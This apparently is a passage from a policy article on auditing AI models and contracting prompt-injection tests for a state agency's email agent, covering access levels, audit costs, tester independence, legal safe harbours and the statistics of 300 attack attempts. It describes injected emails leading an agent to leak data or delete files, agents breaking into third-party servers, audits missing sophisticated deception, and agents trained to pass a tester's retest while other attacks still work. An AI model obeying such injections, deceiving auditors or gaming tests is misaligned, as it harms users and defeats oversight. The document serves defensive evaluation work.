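- AL1 gives black-box access, with the option of switching filters off, and basic information about training and safeguards.
- AL2 adds word probabilities, the filters' verdicts and the ability to retrain the model on the tester's own data.
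- AL3 adds the model's internal states, full access to the filters and detailed internal records.

Every level allows at least 20 business days. The researchers designed the scheme for tests of dangerous capabilities, but AL2 also suits attack tests because it includes the filters' verdicts. They think developers can already provide AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

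*Frontier AI Auditing*, led by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade how much confidence an audit can give. It includes cost estimates but calls them very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Rough cost | Main access | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box, some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, anything the company conceals |
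| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Grey-box, staff interviews, decision records | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | White-box, any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, surprise inspections | Ways of cheating that nobody has foreseen |

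The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

AAL-2 calls for much more red-teaming than AAL-1, but the levels above it don't necessarily bring a harder attack test. Most of what AAL-3 and AAL-4 add is protection against a company that lies to its auditor, for example about secret training runs. Someone buying an email agent gains little from that protection and more from a check that begins at AAL-2, in which the auditor confirms that the tested model is the one customers receive. The configuration problem in UK AISI's retest of GPT-5.5 shows why this check matters.

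*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but that this alone isn't enough for independence. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without relying on the audited company. A buyer that pays for its own test avoids this problem, but the office that chose the product may want it to pass.

A developer can also weaken an audit by withholding information. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that the auditor be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, and that disputes over access go to a neutral arbitrator. Without such rules, a developer could benefit from an audit that found nothing only because the auditor saw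 very little.

### Trade secrets, cost and scarce testers

Developers worry that giving testers deep access could leak trade secrets or model weights. Casper and colleagues reply that testers can run their programs on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. They add that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

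This protects well against simple copying, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that certain outputs could still let a tester reconstruct parts of a model, and Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal its size and design. Other software aims to hide both the model from the tester and the tester's questions from the developer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and UK AISI have tried it only on small systems outside production.

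In attack testing, a list of working attacks may be the most dangerous thing to leak. A black-box test produces such a list too, so restricting the tester's access doesn't remove that risk.

Cost is a stronger objection for ordinary buyers. Even an AAL-1 audit could cost more than many agencies pay for the product. Audits of developers therefore make more sense as a shared expense, with each buyer paying only for a narrower test of its own agent.

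Strict independence rules also shrink an already small pool of testers, since many experts hold shares in AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. It also suggests training academics as auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise rejects a blanket ban on people with past ties to developers. Evaluators are also concentrated in well-resourced places, as Adan and colleagues note, which adds to the shortage.

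### Legal protection and reports of flaws

Researchers whom no developer has invited may lose their accounts or receive legal threats for breaking the terms of use, even if they test in good faith. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* summarises. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend the researcher's account. (The safe harbours in liability proposals protect developers, not testers.)

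The main difficulty is that an honest tester and a criminal can send the same messages. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes protecting only testers who follow published rules, report what they find responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer this protection by contract without waiting for a law, but a developer can waive only its own claims. If an agent under test breaks into a third party's server, as several did in 2026, that party can still sue.

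In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed standard reports for flaws, disclosure programmes that protect the people who report them, and a way to pass each report to every company it may affect. Sharing reports matters for prompt injection because some attacks work on many models, as the Gray Swan competition showed. If only one developer receives a report, other developers' customers could remain exposed.

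### A contract for an email agent

Suppose a state licensing agency buys an email agent for $800,000 a year. The agent reads incoming mail, searches the agency's files, and drafts and sends replies. Its vendor built it on another company's model. Anyone can attempt a prompt injection by emailing the agency.

The table gives the testing terms. Several come from *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* and *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, two articles by TAIRC, a research group that studies the evaluation of AI systems. "Own" marks terms invented for this example.

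| Subject | Term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The agency chooses and pays. The fee doesn't depend on the result, and the tester discloses ties to the vendor and developer. | Fee and disclosure: *Frontier AI Auditing*. Agency's choice: own. |
| Version | The vendor supplies a dated record of the model, instructions, tools, permissions and filters. | TAIRC |
| Safeguards | On for the acceptance test. A second run with filters off is for diagnosis only. | Option to switch filters off: Charnock and colleagues. Rest: own. |
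| Attempt budget | 20 business days to develop attacks on practice tasks, then one attempt at each of 300 new tasks, then up to 100 revised attempts at each of 60 more. | 20 days: EU Code of Practice. Rest: own. |
| Held-out tasks | The agency writes them from its own mail, with personal details replaced. The vendor and developer may not keep them or train on them without consent. | TAIRC, *Frontier AI Auditing* |
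| Failure | The agent sends information to an address the user didn't choose, deletes mail or files, or changes forwarding rules. | Separating completed from blocked actions: TAIRC. List: own. |
| Acceptance | No failure on the 300 tasks, and at least 90% of ordinary tasks completed. | Check on ordinary tasks: TAIRC. Figures: own. |
| Retest | New attacks and tasks before a changed model, tool or filter reaches staff. Urgent repairs go live first. | Approval lapses after major changes: *Frontier AI Auditing*. Rest: own. |
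| Publication | The agency publishes the rates, attempts, version and safeguards within 90 days. Working attacks stay confidential. | Public and restricted reports: TAIRC. Deadline: own. |
| Containment | The test uses a copy of the agent with simulated mail, connected only to the model. A live monitor can end any run. | Anthropic's conditions for outside testers. Simulated mail: own. |
| Legal protection | The vendor and developer won't sue the tester or suspend its account over agreed tests. | Longpre and colleagues (2024) |
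| Remedy | The vendor gets one repair and retest. After a second failure, the agency may cancel and get its money back. | Own |

The agency's security office should hire the tester, because the office buying the agent has a reason to want the agent to pass. The vendor must get the developer's written consent before the agency awards the contract. Large developers may refuse to change their standard terms, as GSA's contractors complained. If they do, the agency would have to choose a product built on a different model.

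Federal policy already supports secret tasks. According to TAIRC, OMB memorandum M-25-22 tells agencies to use test data that the vendor can't see for continuing independent evaluation. The tasks in this example can't be completely secret, because the agent sends each one to the developer's servers. The ban on keeping tasks therefore depends partly on trusting the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests planting distinctive text in the test material so that a tester can later check whether a model was trained on it.

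TAIRC recommends recording how far each attack got. If the agent tries to send a file to a stranger and a fixed rule stops it, the model has failed but the product has blocked the attack. If the agent prepares the email and waits for a person's approval, the tester should report that separately, since a busy employee might approve it.

Whenever an attacker misuses a tool in the stage with 100 revised attempts per task, the agent needs a person's approval to use that tool until it passes a retest. This limits the damage without requiring the agency to give up the product. The stage doesn't decide acceptance, because even well-protected products, such as Claude Opus 5 with its safeguards on, fail in some scenarios when attackers get many tries.

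Retests could cost more than the first test. If two testers each charge $2,000 a day, a 20-day first test costs $80,000, a tenth of the yearly price. A ten-day retest costs $40,000, so a vendor that changed its model every two months would cause $240,000 of retests a year. The vendor should pay the agency a set fee for each retest it causes, which would give it a reason to make fewer, larger changes. The agency should still choose and pay the tester.

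Agencies that use the same product could also share results, though they may need an instruction to do so. TAIRC reports that the Government Accountability Office reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies in April 2026 and found that none was systematically collecting lessons from those purchases.

After acceptance, the agency may suspend the agent on a credible report of a new attack. It must give a written reason and name the test that would end the suspension. As reported, the GSA clause doesn't require this.

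### What 300 attempts without a failure show

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If the true rate were 1% or more, the agent would pass less than 5% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 1% per attempt. That still isn't low for an agent that strangers can email, since an attacker can send hundreds of emails. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

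The rule also rejects some good products. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail the test about 26% of the time. The agency could instead allow one failure in 473 attempts, which gives the same 1% bound and lets that agent pass about 92% of the time. The agency must choose the rule before testing starts. If it extended the test to 473 attempts only after seeing one failure in the first 300, an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

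Attempts can easily fail to be independent. If the 300 tasks are really 30 tasks, each worded in ten slightly different ways, and the agent always treats all ten alike, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 9.5%. The tester also stops revising its attacks before the 300 attempts begin, because revising them along the way would make each attempt depend on earlier ones and the calculation would no longer apply.

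Even with independent attempts, the bound covers only attacks like those the tester tried, on tasks like those the agency wrote. The formula doesn't account for the attacker's skill, so 300 weak attacks give the same 1% as 300 excellent ones. Gray Swan's automated attacker, for example, found nothing on Anthropic's latest models until retraining made it stronger. A bound calculated from the older attacker's failures would have been arithmetically correct but almost useless for predicting how the retrained one would do. The agency's published result should therefore identify the tester, the time it had and the kinds of attack it used.

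A fixed threshold also gives the vendor a target to train for. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of this as Goodhart's law, people's tendency to improve a measure instead of what it is supposed to measure. After a failed test, the vendor needs to see the successful attacks to repair the agent, but it could use them to train the agent to recognise that tester's style. The agent could then pass the retest while other attacks still worked.

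Repeated testing creates a similar problem even if the vendor changes nothing. An agent with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. The contract therefore allows only one retest after a failure. The retest should use new tasks and a second tester who hasn't seen the first one's attacks. The first tester can separately check that the repairs stop the old attacks, but those results shouldn't count towards the 300.
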